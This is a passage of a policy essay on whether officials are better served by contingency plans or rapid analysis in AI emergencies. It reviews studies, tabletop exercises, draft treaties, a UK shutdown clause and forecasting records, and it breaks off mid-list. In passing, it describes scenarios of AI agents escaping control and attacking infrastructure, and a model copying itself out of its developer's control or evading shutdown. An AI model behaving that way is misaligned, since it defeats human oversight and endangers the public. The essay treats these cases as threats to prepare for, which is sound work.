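Early in an emergency, a rapid-response team may have only an estimate to offer, so it matters whether officials take in how uncertain it is. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested this with 400 people, most of them at workshops or head offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only about a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers and aid agency staff.

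Participants guessed how much a programme, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrolment by assigning probabilities to a range of outcomes. They then saw two invented study results, one of them well above or below their guess, and guessed again. The results had narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none.

People changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the interval, although that result was noisier and often not statistically significant. In Vivalt and Coville's simulation, a typical respondent who reads six studies ends up believing the programme is about 9 per cent more effective than an ideal reasoner would, with a range of likely effects 31 per cent narrower. These biases did not differ significantly between policymakers and researchers.

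People did react to uncertainty when real money was at stake. In another part of the experiment, 308 participants divided a small fund between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Seeing wide intervals reduced the share for cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points, while seeing better results raised it by 7.1 points.

Participants also responded more to precision when they saw a study's sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. A forecaster estimating whether an AI agent shut down the ports has no sample size to report, but she could say how many similar incidents she based her estimate on.

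These results are useful to anyone writing for officials, whether months ahead or overnight. They don't show whether producing analysis quickly is worthwhile, because the participants weren't dealing with a crisis. The median participant spent 32 minutes answering questions about subjects like school enrolment.

### What officials say they need

Speed comes up more often when researchers ask officials what keeps them from using research. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covered 145 studies, mainly on health policy. The most common barriers were poor access to good, relevant research and a lack of timely research. The most common aids were collaboration between researchers and policymakers, and better relationships and skills. Either rapid analysis or advance plans could address the lack of timely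 research, because a plan written in advance is already available when an event it fits occurs.

Avey and Desch (2014), in *What Do Policymakers Want From Us?*, surveyed current and former senior national security officials in the United States. The officials followed academic research but often found its most technical methods unhelpful, particularly when scholars used them for their own sake. This finding is relevant to access and to the form of a document, but it gives no reason to prefer writing the document before or after a crisis.

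DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees involved in 25 trials that had gone well but not led to adoption, and 45 city policymakers who had no part in the trials, what would most help them adopt a successful message. Both groups ranked priority from decision-makers highly, and rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as least helpful. In an AI crisis moment, decision-makers give the issue that priority for a while, which is a reason to finish the rest of the work beforehand.

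These survey answers could mislead, because an official who ignored a report for political reasons may prefer to say that it came too late, to avoid giving offense. None of the surveys was about AI policy staff, who may have different complaints.

### Officials in invented emergencies

The closest evidence on AI comes from tabletop exercises, in which people play out an invented emergency. The research organisation RAND runs many of them. Girven, who works on them, counts 52 sessions on nine scenarios over about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total at hundreds of simulations.

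Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four of these two-hour sessions. Fifty people played cabinet-level officials advising the US president. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts, 15 of them junior. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. The second half is set a week later, when investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls.

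In every session the players wanted to know who was responsible, because the possible answers called for incompatible actions. If China had attacked, they wanted to move forces to head off further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan, but if an AI agent had escaped, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. This fits Leicht's argument that attribution deserves more investment. The players also looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

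At one point the group, under pressure, had to decide which infrastructure to protect and did not know where to start. They used the Department of Homeland Security's existing list of critical sectors because it was available, then found that they needed more detail than it gave.

The players lacked the means to analyse an AI model quickly, to shut down particular systems and to communicate securely if the agent had compromised the telephone network. They also wanted a detailed response plan written before the crisis. They therefore asked for both prepared work and rapid analysis, but the design of the exercise encouraged these requests. RAND aimed to learn which capabilities and "playbooks" players wanted, and its note-takers recorded needs they inferred from the discussion as well as those players stated. A session run this way is likely to produce a list of missing playbooks in any scenario.

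*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three RAND sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials played cabinet members whose government had backed an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was.

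A government can write down a threshold in advance, but to judge an unfamiliar model it needs skilled people and access to the model, which it also has to arrange in advance. Rapid analysis therefore requires preparation too, which people tend to overlook when they treat the decision as a simple choice between plans and speed.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions in which 119 officials, analysts and subject experts played through a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Their main request was early warning, and they gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance. They might have asked for something else if the scenario had begun with a warning.

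*Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* describes games run by Sentinel in which players act as themselves instead of as ministers, and language models generate the results of their actions. Players often began by making sure that they and their families were safe. One player liked to post a public warning early and gather a group around the problem. The games also showed that Sentinel lacked some contacts, since guests sometimes had links to people it could not have reached at short notice. Sentinel exists to respond quickly, yet much of its advice is about what to do beforehand, including storing food and deciding how to handle one's investments. The games are mostly evidence about access to people and personal readiness.

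Exercises like these can uncover questions that nobody has thought about, but they are not experiments. No comparison group had the plan or the analysts that the players lacked, so it is impossible to tell whether either would have improved the decisions. In RAND's format, the organisers write the second half of the crisis beforehand, so a group that chose well in the first half faces much the same situation as one that chose badly. RAND also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between sessions, and it chose players for their experience and availability. Someone playing a minister for two hours also does not risk losing their job or votes over a bad decision.

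### A direct test

None of this research compares the two approaches directly. DellaVigna and colleagues list ten other studies of whether organisations adopt evidence. The factors examined in those studies range from sample size to manager turnover, but none of the studies examined how soon the evidence arrived. Smith and colleagues suggest future sessions in which players could attribute the attack quickly, or would receive a ready-made playbook to criticise. If RAND randomly assigned groups to either kind of session, that would be a step towards a proper test.

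A full version would put many small groups of officials through an AI emergency, with one of four kinds of help:

1. *Briefing only*: the group hears the facts known at the time.
2. *Plan*: it also has a contingency plan and some draft legal text, written beforehand.
3. *Analysts*: it has no plan, but a team answers its questions and writes it a memo overnight.
4. *Both*: the analysts have the plan and can adapt it.

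The planners and the analysts should have the same number of working hours, or the test will only show that more work is better. Planners would have to finish before the organisers randomly chose each group's scenario from a long list. Otherwise the plan would fit better than real plans do. Some groups would then receive a plan for the wrong emergency, and the organisers could count how many adopted it anyway. That would test the claim about solutions that don't fit the problem, which Cohen and colleagues left out of their simulation.

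Each game should last two days, to give the analysts a night to work. At the end, the group would sign a short order. Judges who did not know what help the group had received would score the order against facts known only to the organisers, such as a logistics firm's mistake with administrator rights. The organisers would also record how long the group took to make its first decision. They could plant a harmless, unusual detail in each document, such as a reporting deadline of 31 hours, and check whether it appeared in the order to see if the group had used that document.

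Suppose 30 per cent of groups with one kind of help reached a sound decision, against 60 per cent with another. An experiment would need about 42 groups for each kind of help to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Testing all four kinds would require 168 groups, or 840 people at five to a group. At RAND's pace of 52 sessions a year, that would take more than three years. Testing only plans against analysts would halve the number, but it would leave out the combination that ranks highest in the cost model. If the true rates were 40 and 60 per cent, each kind of help would need about 97 groups.

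A trial in actual legislative offices would be more realistic. An organisation could randomly choose half the offices in a legislature to receive its plan, offer the others an overnight memo service, and wait for an event. It could then record which offices quoted the material or called with questions. But it could not tell which approach led to better law, because all the offices vote on the same bills.

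A game cannot easily reproduce years of getting officials used to an idea. As a partial remedy, half the groups given a plan could spend an afternoon with its authors three months before the game. If those groups used the plan much more often than groups that first saw it on the day of the game, a small policy team should shift some of its time from drafting to talking to officials.

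## The plans and draft laws already written for an AI crisis

Anyone running that experiment could hand out real documents. Researchers, campaigners and legislators have written treaty articles, a power to shut down data centres, a checklist for advocates and a scenario that runs to 2040. An official in a hurry would want to know what triggers each one, who has to act, which law allows them to, how much of the wording is ready to sign, and when it was last revised.

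### Treaties

In a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues set three conditions for a treaty that is drafted in advance and kept until it is needed. States must agree beforehand on its core, including their obligations and, in outline, how to deal with a party that breaks it. Its parts must be separable. Governments must be able to carry it out through existing enforcement bodies. The paper's model is an American draft on refrigerant gases, which was ready years before states adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

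Someone still has to turn these requirements into a treaty. For example, crossing a red line would trigger a protocol, such as reporting a threat from AI-designed biological weapons, but the paper leaves states to define the exact lines. It also lets drafters postpone enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty. States are likely to argue longest over those subjects, so a treaty prepared this way could still be months from signature when the crisis came.

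Some of the recommendations need no treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. Governments could give their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, a formal role in a crisis and funding for it. That role would already be in place when a crisis began, so officials could use the institutes even if nobody remembered the paper that proposed it.

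Wilkinson and colleagues also want diplomatic back-channels, modeled on the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. The AI talks that the United States and China proposed in 2026 might provide one. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the talks should remain a modest exchange of technical practice and exclude export controls. Such talks would be poorly suited to negotiating a treaty, but the experts on each side would at least know whom to contact.

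*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is much closer to usable text. Its numbered articles aim to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people), and its notes cite arms control precedents. A revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), drops the earlier draft's strong central authority and leaves most of the checking to the main parties, chiefly the United States and China, and their intelligence services. It concedes that the United States would lose its lead in AI under the deal and that inspections could leak secrets.

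A government that signed such a text would then have to set up a way to enforce it. *Article IX* of the draft treaty, which covers limits on research, requires each party to create or empower an agency, set penalties, and change its laws so that the agency can impose them. The American cities that tested new letters and then abandoned them had far less to set up. The draft also doesn't specify which events should bring it into use, so someone has to persuade governments that the crisis they are in calls for it.

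The most ambitious plan is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which is written as a story. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, and all AI research becomes public, which lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The project recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but doesn't expect governments to follow it. The consequences in the story are the project's predictions of what would happen if they did.

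The project tells a story so that it can apply what it calls *scenario scrutiny*. A planner tries to write a detailed, plausible account of a proposal succeeding, and often finds that the proposal works less well than it seemed or has unpleasant side effects. The project has therefore written supplements on problems that a list of recommendations could leave out, such as secret AI projects and how the deal might weaken over time. Its list of supplements includes no draft treaty or bill.

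An obvious weakness of scenario scrutiny is that the planner also decides how everyone else in the story behaves. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks Plan A goes wrong here. It attracts China by offering access to algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better drafting would not remove this conflict, which the draft agreement shares. A frightening enough crisis might change what Washington would accept, but Plan A depends on that happening.

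### Emergency plans at home

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines for emergencies at generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a revised and retitled version of the emergency response paper from 2025, describes both documents. It calls for regulators to go further and require *frontier safety policies*, in which a developer commits to particular safeguards if tests show that its model has a dangerous capability.

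A test result is a convenient trigger because officials don't first have to work out who caused a disaster. But it mostly serves prevention. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this when they compare their measures to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes. An official whose ports have just stopped working needs a plan for responding to a crisis that has already begun.

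The laws and codes compared with China's do include some triggers with numerical deadlines. California requires developers to report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's code of practice allows two days when an incident causes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. That is a long time in an emergency like the one at the port. If it had happened in Rotterdam, the developer could have waited until Thursday afternoon to report it. By then the overnight memo would have been a day old, and its explanation of the cause would still have been a guess.

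*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that company policies also concentrate on stopping harm and neglect how companies and governments would work together if prevention failed. One of its examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, leaving it unclear how serious the situation is. Existing policies have no explicit trigger for this case.

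Mengesha's remedy is a public registry. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan setting out what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would be used to find gaps and conflicts between the plans. To discourage empty promises, a company might post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its trigger was met. Mengesha expects companies to resist, since a fixed trigger takes away freedom they may want later. He also warns that without steady funding, the monitoring behind such plans is reduced to occasional check-ins.

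### A checklist, and ideas without advocates

Advocates outside government may also need contingency plans. One advocate argued for them in a memo written for an event in early 2026. The memo compares the coming crisis moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic pushed every other subject aside. Many people in AI policy expect such a moment, but when the memo's writer asked what they would do, they typically said they would fly to Washington and talk to everyone they knew. The memo recommends that every AI organisation keep a list of specific tasks for the one to three crises it considers most likely, and revise the list twice a year. The organisation should then use the list to work out what it will wish it had already done, which will likely include getting to know officials' staff and the people who work for those staff.

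The writer expects most of the guesses about crises to be wrong, and admits they haven't finished such a plan either. Moving too soon is also risky, because an advocate who declares a crisis that never comes makes officials less willing to listen to other advocates. According to an advocate, some readers found plans based on the memo helpful after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, but this is so far unconfirmed.

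The first yearly revision of a plan matters more than the second, though the second takes a small team little work if the plan is only a checklist. In the cost model, a plan is assumed to lose 39 per cent of its value each year. If each revision fully restores that value, a plan revised once a year keeps about 79 per cent of its value on average, and one revised twice a year keeps about 89 per cent. A plan left unrevised for two years averages about 64 per cent over that time.

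Another complaint is that many ideas have nobody to take them to decision-makers. An advocate who had promoted model legislation in Congress listed eleven of these "orphaned" policies, including a hotline for AI incidents and an antitrust waiver to let AI companies discuss safety standards. The advocate estimated that the field had at least three researchers for every person presenting their ideas to officials. The suggested remedy is for researchers to write the bills themselves, and a bill may need only three pages.

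Drafting a law also exposes problems that a report can miss. Congressional staff kept asking the advocate's group which department would run its proposed new office. The group considered the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but learned from employees there that the agency did not want to enforce safety rules. The group settled on a new office in the Commerce Department. Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same thing in December 2024, but the similarity alone does not show that his office got the idea from the group.

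One reader objected that most proposals should not be drafted, because a few are worth far more than the rest and some would do harm. The reader judged only four of the eleven to be clearly good. The advocate agreed that ideas need filtering but thought people spent far too much time producing them compared with drafting. The experiment with Brazilian mayors gives the advocate's complaint some support, but it doesn't establish how many advocates the field needs. The advocate also wants funders to move money from research to advocacy, and so has a stake in the answer.

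### A British power to shut down AI

*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* raises the question of who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency. The Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors have proposed an answer for Britain alone. Their clause, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), would allow regulations to give a secretary of state "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The proposal became known as the "kill switch", the term used in Computer Weekly's report, *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

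The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that something has compromised a network or information system the bill covers, that an AI system in a data centre caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the result poses a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Within seven days of giving an order, the minister would have to report the reasons to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each House.

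Suppose Parliament had passed the clause word for word on Monday, and on Tuesday morning the port emergency struck three British ports. An official would still have to supply:

1. *The power.* The clause says that regulations "may" confer it. Until ministers make those regulations, nobody can order a shutdown.
2. *The cause.* Until the agent's developer phones at two in the afternoon, the minister may lack reasonable grounds to blame an AI system.
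3. *The scale.* The clause gives no number for "large-scale". A lawyer has to advise whether three ports are enough.
4. *The target.* Somebody must find out which data centres run the agent and what else runs in them. If one also serves a hospital, the clause offers no test for weighing the harm.
5. *A way to reach the operator.* The regulations must make operators provide secure channels and hold regular exercises, but on the day after the vote none will have done so.
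6. *A penalty for refusing.* The clause makes it an offence to break requirements that the regulations impose on operators. The regulations would have to say that obeying the order is one of them.
7. *The order.* It must name the system, the operator and a deadline.
8. *The way back.* The regulations must set out what an operator has to do before it restarts, and somebody has to write that procedure.

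Ministers could settle most of the legal and practical points beforehand by writing good regulations and keeping a template for the order. The cause, scale and target depend on the event, so the rapid response has to identify them. The clause still prepares for a crisis better than most of the other documents, because it names who acts and requires rehearsals.

Its supporters have also kept working on it. The Commons had not considered it by 3 June, and Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records a 16 June debate on new clauses. The *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (UK Parliament, 2026) includes a revised version that Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron had proposed in the House of Lords by 21 August. This version covers companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale as well as data centre operators, and adds prison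 terms of up to two years.

The revision introduced a mistake. Both versions require ministers to tell a company about its right to go to the High Court when they use "powers under subsection (6)". In the Commons version, subsection (6) contains the powers to close premises and turn off systems. The Lords version moves those powers to subsection (7) and puts the new prison terms in subsection (6), but the cross-reference was not updated. A parliamentary drafter could correct this in a minute, but if ministers adopted the text during an emergency, the mistake might go unnoticed until a company's lawyers found it.

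Another criticism of the clause, reported in ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, is that British firms would still depend on foreign technology. The institutions named in a plan can also change within months. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* notes that the science and technology department which proposed the bill no longer exists and that another department has taken over the bill. A contingency plan that lists the old department's phone numbers would need updating.

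| Document | Trigger | Who acts | Legal basis | How close to adoptable text | Revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Red lines and conditions for states to define | States, international bodies, AI institutes | Left to states | Requirements for a text | No revision known |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | None | The parties, chiefly the US and China | A new agreement and new national laws | Full articles with commentary | Yes, from a draft treaty |
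| AI Futures Project | None (a deal in 2029 in the story) | The US and China | A new international deal | Scenario with policy supplements | No revision known |
| Zhang and colleagues | A model crosses a capability threshold | Developers and Chinese regulators | Existing emergency system, plus new requirements | Advice to regulators | Yes, in 2026 |
| Mengesha | Thresholds that each participant files | A public authority, companies and agencies | Not yet created | Design for a registry | No revision known |
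| Checklist memo | One to three crises that the organisation picks | The organisation's own staff | None needed | Advice and a sample checklist | Light edits before posting |
| UK Parliament: shutdown clause | A minister's reasonable belief in an AI emergency | Secretary of State | Regulations under the bill | Legal text without the regulations | Yes, in the Lords |

### The objection from emergency powers

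Some people worry mainly about how governments would use such plans. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, raised this concern about American state governors in October 2026. Many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. After declaring a disaster, many governors can suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. With so much public fear of AI, officials might get used to invoking these powers before any emergency had occurred.

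Cato does not want to leave governors powerless. It wants legislatures to set the limits now:

- An objective finding should trigger the powers, for example a finding by a technical body independent of the company involved that AI has disrupted the power grid.
- A declaration should lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- Declarations should expire after a fixed time, and each renewal should need a new vote and new evidence.
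- The law should list which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones.

The British clause would do badly on this list. The minister's own belief is enough to trigger it, and no independent body has to confirm that belief. Parliament gets a report and perhaps a debate, but an order needs no vote to stay in force and has no expiry date. The enforcement powers include "any other action necessary to control the risk". The clause gives a right to go to the High Court over those enforcement powers, but not over the shutdown order itself.

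An objective trigger also slows the response. In the port emergency, an independent body might need a week to confirm what the developer recognised in an afternoon. Cato says its reforms would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours, but it doesn't explain how that fits with waiting for a finding. One compromise would let a minister act on reasonable belief for three days, after which the order would lapse unless an independent body had confirmed that AI was involved.

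The main reply to the objection is that rules restrain power better when legislators write them before anyone is tempted to abuse it. Cato agrees, and says that during the pandemic Pennsylvania, Kentucky and Ohio limited their governors' powers only after the governors had used them and the argument had become partisan. Its Michigan example supports the reply less well. The state's Supreme Court struck down a law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Legislators had written that law calmly in 1945, but it failed to restrain governors because it had no time limit. Anyone who drafts an emergency power should therefore include the limits in the same text, since officials who adopt it in a hurry are unlikely to add them.

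### Signs of use

Readers can learn a good deal about readiness from these plans and draft laws by checking whether each one names who would act, cites a legal power and fits current institutions. It is much harder to tell whether officials have used them, even in Britain, where several proposals have reached Parliament.

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). According to TIME, it recommended giving the government powers to compel companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models. A year later, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The idea is the same, but nothing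 public connects the two proposals.

The government then put forward its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with details left to later regulations. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Neither account mentions a shutdown power. Lord Tarassenko's proposals to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers resemble Chatham House's advice from March, which he may have read, but Mondaq traces the proposals to recent cyber incidents, including the Hugging Face attack.

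Outsiders can evidently get their own wording before a legislature. Baroness Kidron has proposed a clause that would keep AI products off the British market unless the institute had confirmed that they could not cross certain red lines, such as evading shutdown. Her explanatory note cites the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal that campaigners launched at the United Nations in 2025. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the campaign group ControlAI went further and wrote an entire bill against superintelligence, which Sobel introduced. The article also notes that such private members' bills very rarely become law.

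If the government did take up the shutdown clause, its wording could provide better evidence. The phrase "AI security or operational emergency" is unusual enough that finding it in the government's text would suggest copying. The faulty cross-reference would be an even stronger sign, if no drafter caught it. Mengesha's registry would help researchers count the plans that went unused, if they could see the filings.

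## The record of monitoring, forecasting and rapid-investigation teams

Forecasts are easier to judge than draft laws, because each forecast has a deadline after which anyone can compare the probability with what happened. A draft law can sit unused for years without anyone learning whether it would have worked. Teams that watch for emergencies have therefore built up a record that the writers of plans lack, but it covers what the teams predicted and only rarely what officials did in response.

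### From a news item to a probability

A rapid-response team has to notice an event, estimate how serious it could become, find its cause, and get advice to someone who can act. Few teams do all four. Sentinel, which publishes a weekly risk brief, mostly does the first two.

Sentinel uses language models to first filter the millions of news items it collects each week. Its forecasters then discuss what remains and estimate the probabilities of events that could lead to a catastrophe. Its brief gives a combined probability for each question, followed by a range. The group also monitors social media. Its founders, posting as rai and NunoSempere (2025) in *Sentinel*, considered tracking about 100,000 Reddit forums, at roughly 50 cents each for a shallow reading. They found that a cheap model could do most of the filtering and an expensive one could refine the results.

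According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), professional forecasters beat AI systems by a large margin in four quarterly tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus and were still ahead of every individual system in May 2026. Some developers have claimed that their systems match the best human forecasters, but most tested them on questions whose answers were already known, and nobody has reliably reproduced those results on live questions.

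This work is cheap by government standards. In November 2025 Sentinel was spending about $300,000 a year, including about $85,000 for five part-time forecasters paid below the market rate. It had the equivalent of half a full-time engineer. The founders wanted about $1.6 million and had raised $700,000.

None of that $700,000 was for responding to emergencies. rai and NunoSempere estimated what they would need for that: $130,000 for an alert system that would also record volunteers' skills, $150,000 a year for someone to run the response, $45,000 for three drills, and a $100,000 reserve they could spend within 24 hours. The total, $425,000, was more than the whole organisation was spending at the time.

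Sentinel has a list of reservists. Its *Emergency response team* describes the ideal recruit as a "capable stray", someone able and independent who can drop everything at short notice, which often means someone without an ordinary job. By July 2026 Sentinel was calling the team "somewhat inactive" and was still looking for someone to lead it. Some early sceptics had advised the founders to stick to forecasting and leave the response to others. The founders disagreed, but a lack of money has largely limited Sentinel to forecasting.

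### The argument for watching instead of planning

Sentinel's founders prefer this work to long-range planning for two main reasons. The first, from their funding memo, is that institutions can plan only for what is respectable in calm times. The second is that some people are very good at predicting events a few months ahead, whereas a detailed forecast of the next several years is likely to be wrong about something important.

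The first reason holds for governments, because a ministry that wrote a plan for shutting down the country's data centres would have to justify it if it leaked. It applies less to outsiders, who have already drafted a treaty against superintelligence and a shutdown power for Britain. Concern about respectability does more to limit who will read such plans before a crisis than who can write them.

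The second reason is partly arithmetic. If a scenario needs five things to happen in turn, and each has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a 17 per cent chance. rai and NunoSempere think this problem affects scenarios like those of the AI Futures Project, and that some factor outside a scenario will probably upset it. For example, they suggest that AI might matter sooner through autonomous drones than through language models, or that public anger about data centres' water use might slow AI down.

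But officials can reuse separable clauses even if the scenario they were written for never happens, so the objection is strongest against contingency plans tied to one chain of events.

Forecasting an event months ahead also requires some visible sign that it is coming. Aircraft carriers, for example, take weeks to cross an ocean, and people photograph them on the way. Outsiders get no such warning when an AI agent misbehaves during a developer's internal test, so a good record of forecasting wars may not carry over to AI emergencies.

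### How good the forecasts were

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) over many questions. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Sentinel's score in November 2025 was 0.1777.

rai and NunoSempere admit that they don't know what to compare this with, because they don't select questions by difficulty. The problem is a serious one. A forecaster who knew the exact chance of every event would still score 0.1777 on average if each of those chances were about 23 per cent. If each were 5 per cent, the same ideal forecaster would score 0.0475, and 0.1777 would be poor. Without another team's answers to the same questions, the score shows only that Sentinel does better than a coin.

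Its dated forecasts on American military action are more informative. In early November 2025 Sentinel (2025) put the chance of a US airstrike on Venezuelan soil before December at 52 per cent, down from 61 per cent a week earlier. No strike came by then. In mid-December its forecasters gave a 70 per cent chance of a strike on Venezuelan land within three months, and by 5 January the United States had struck the country and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The forecasters were right to expect a strike, but they expected it too early. An official would have had enough warning to prepare a contingency plan, but cancelling staff leave in November would have been premature.

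The price on the betting market Polymarket was also 50 per cent in early November. Officials could have looked that up themselves, so part of Sentinel's value must come from choosing the questions and explaining the answers.

The summaries that Sentinel (2026) issued with recordings of its briefs give six successive estimates of the chance that the United States would strike Iran before April 2026.

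| Date of brief | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 59% | 55–65% |
| 19 January | 34% | 20–70% |
| 26 January | 66% | 50–78% |
| 2 February | 52% | 40–70% |
| 16 February | 69% | 58–90% |
| 23 February | 66% | 55–75% |

The United States struck before the deadline. The six estimates have an average Brier score of 0.19, somewhat better than a constant forecast of 50 per cent, but they all concern one event, so they amount to a single test. The estimate fell to 34 per cent after Iran halted planned executions of protesters, then nearly doubled a week later as American forces moved into the region. A weekly service is meant to provide frequent updates like these, but an official who read only the 19 January brief would have come away with the wrong impression.

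One of the six figures is probably a misprint. On 16 February the summary gave a 69 per cent chance of a strike before April and 48 per cent before July. These cannot both be right, because any strike before April is also a strike before July. If someone swapped the two numbers, correcting the error worsens the average score to 0.22. A team that works to a weekly deadline will make mistakes like this, and in an emergency it would have less time to catch them.

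Sentinel also says that Samotsvety, a forecasting team Sempere co-founded, foresaw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead. Sentinel describes what could have followed, such as flying people out before Ukraine introduced the draft, but this is hypothetical because its response team did not yet exist.

### Forecasting AI

Forecasters have done worse on AI than on most other subjects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 participants. Some were experts in a relevant field and others were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

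Both groups greatly underestimated how well language models would do on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The superforecasters underestimated progress the most, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* This is a concern for Sentinel because several of its forecasters are superforecasters.

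Forecasters have adjusted their views since the tournament closed, a month before the release of ChatGPT, but perhaps not by enough. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026. Its survey on automated research, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, still found low median forecasts, but with wide disagreement. A quarter of the superforecasters, for example, expected AI to solve at least 60 per cent of a set of hard programming problems by 2030.

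Forecasts can also err in the other direction. The blogger behind Planned Obsolescence recorded her predictions for 2025 in December 2024 and marked them a year later. She had been somewhat too optimistic about AI's test scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. This is only one person's record, but it suggests that test scores and economic effects need not move together. Political shocks may depend more on economic effects, whereas the tournament's AI results concern test scores.

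Planners who underestimate progress start too late. A team that believes a dangerous capability is five years off will postpone its contingency plan until next year, and the event may come first. Plans triggered by a capability instead of a date, like the frontier safety policies that Zhang and colleagues want in China, hold up best against this mistake, because the trigger can still be right when the expected timing is completely wrong.

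The same bias can stop a rapid-response team from raising an alert. Suppose the team alerts officials whenever it estimates at least a 10 per cent chance of a serious AI incident within a month. If the true chance is 20 per cent but its forecasters estimate 8 per cent, the team won't alert them. Unlike a finished document, the team can correct itself as news comes in, but only if the event gives some warning and somebody is checking past errors.

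### From a forecast to advice

The Swift Centre describes policy as a prediction of what is likely to happen and a prediction of how an intervention would change that. Forecasting teams mostly supply the first, so an official with an accurate probability still has most of her work to do.

On 20 April 2026, in response to Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed governments that month, Sempere (2026) reported in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* a 14 per cent chance that a cyberattack or campaign would cause more than $15 billion of damage within a year. A minister considering a $50 million programme to protect hospitals and power stations would also need to know how much the programme would reduce that chance. A reduction of just one percentage point would prevent at least $150 million of expected damage and easily justify the spending, but the money would be wasted if the programme made no difference.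 The brief gave no information about the likely effect of such a programme, and a weekly survey of world events could not reasonably be expected to.

The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, tried to join the two predictions in a competition in early 2026. Its professional forecasters produced estimates, with their reasoning, on five subjects:

- how autonomous frontier AI will become;
- jobs in British finance and IT;
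- the risk that an AI investment bubble bursts;
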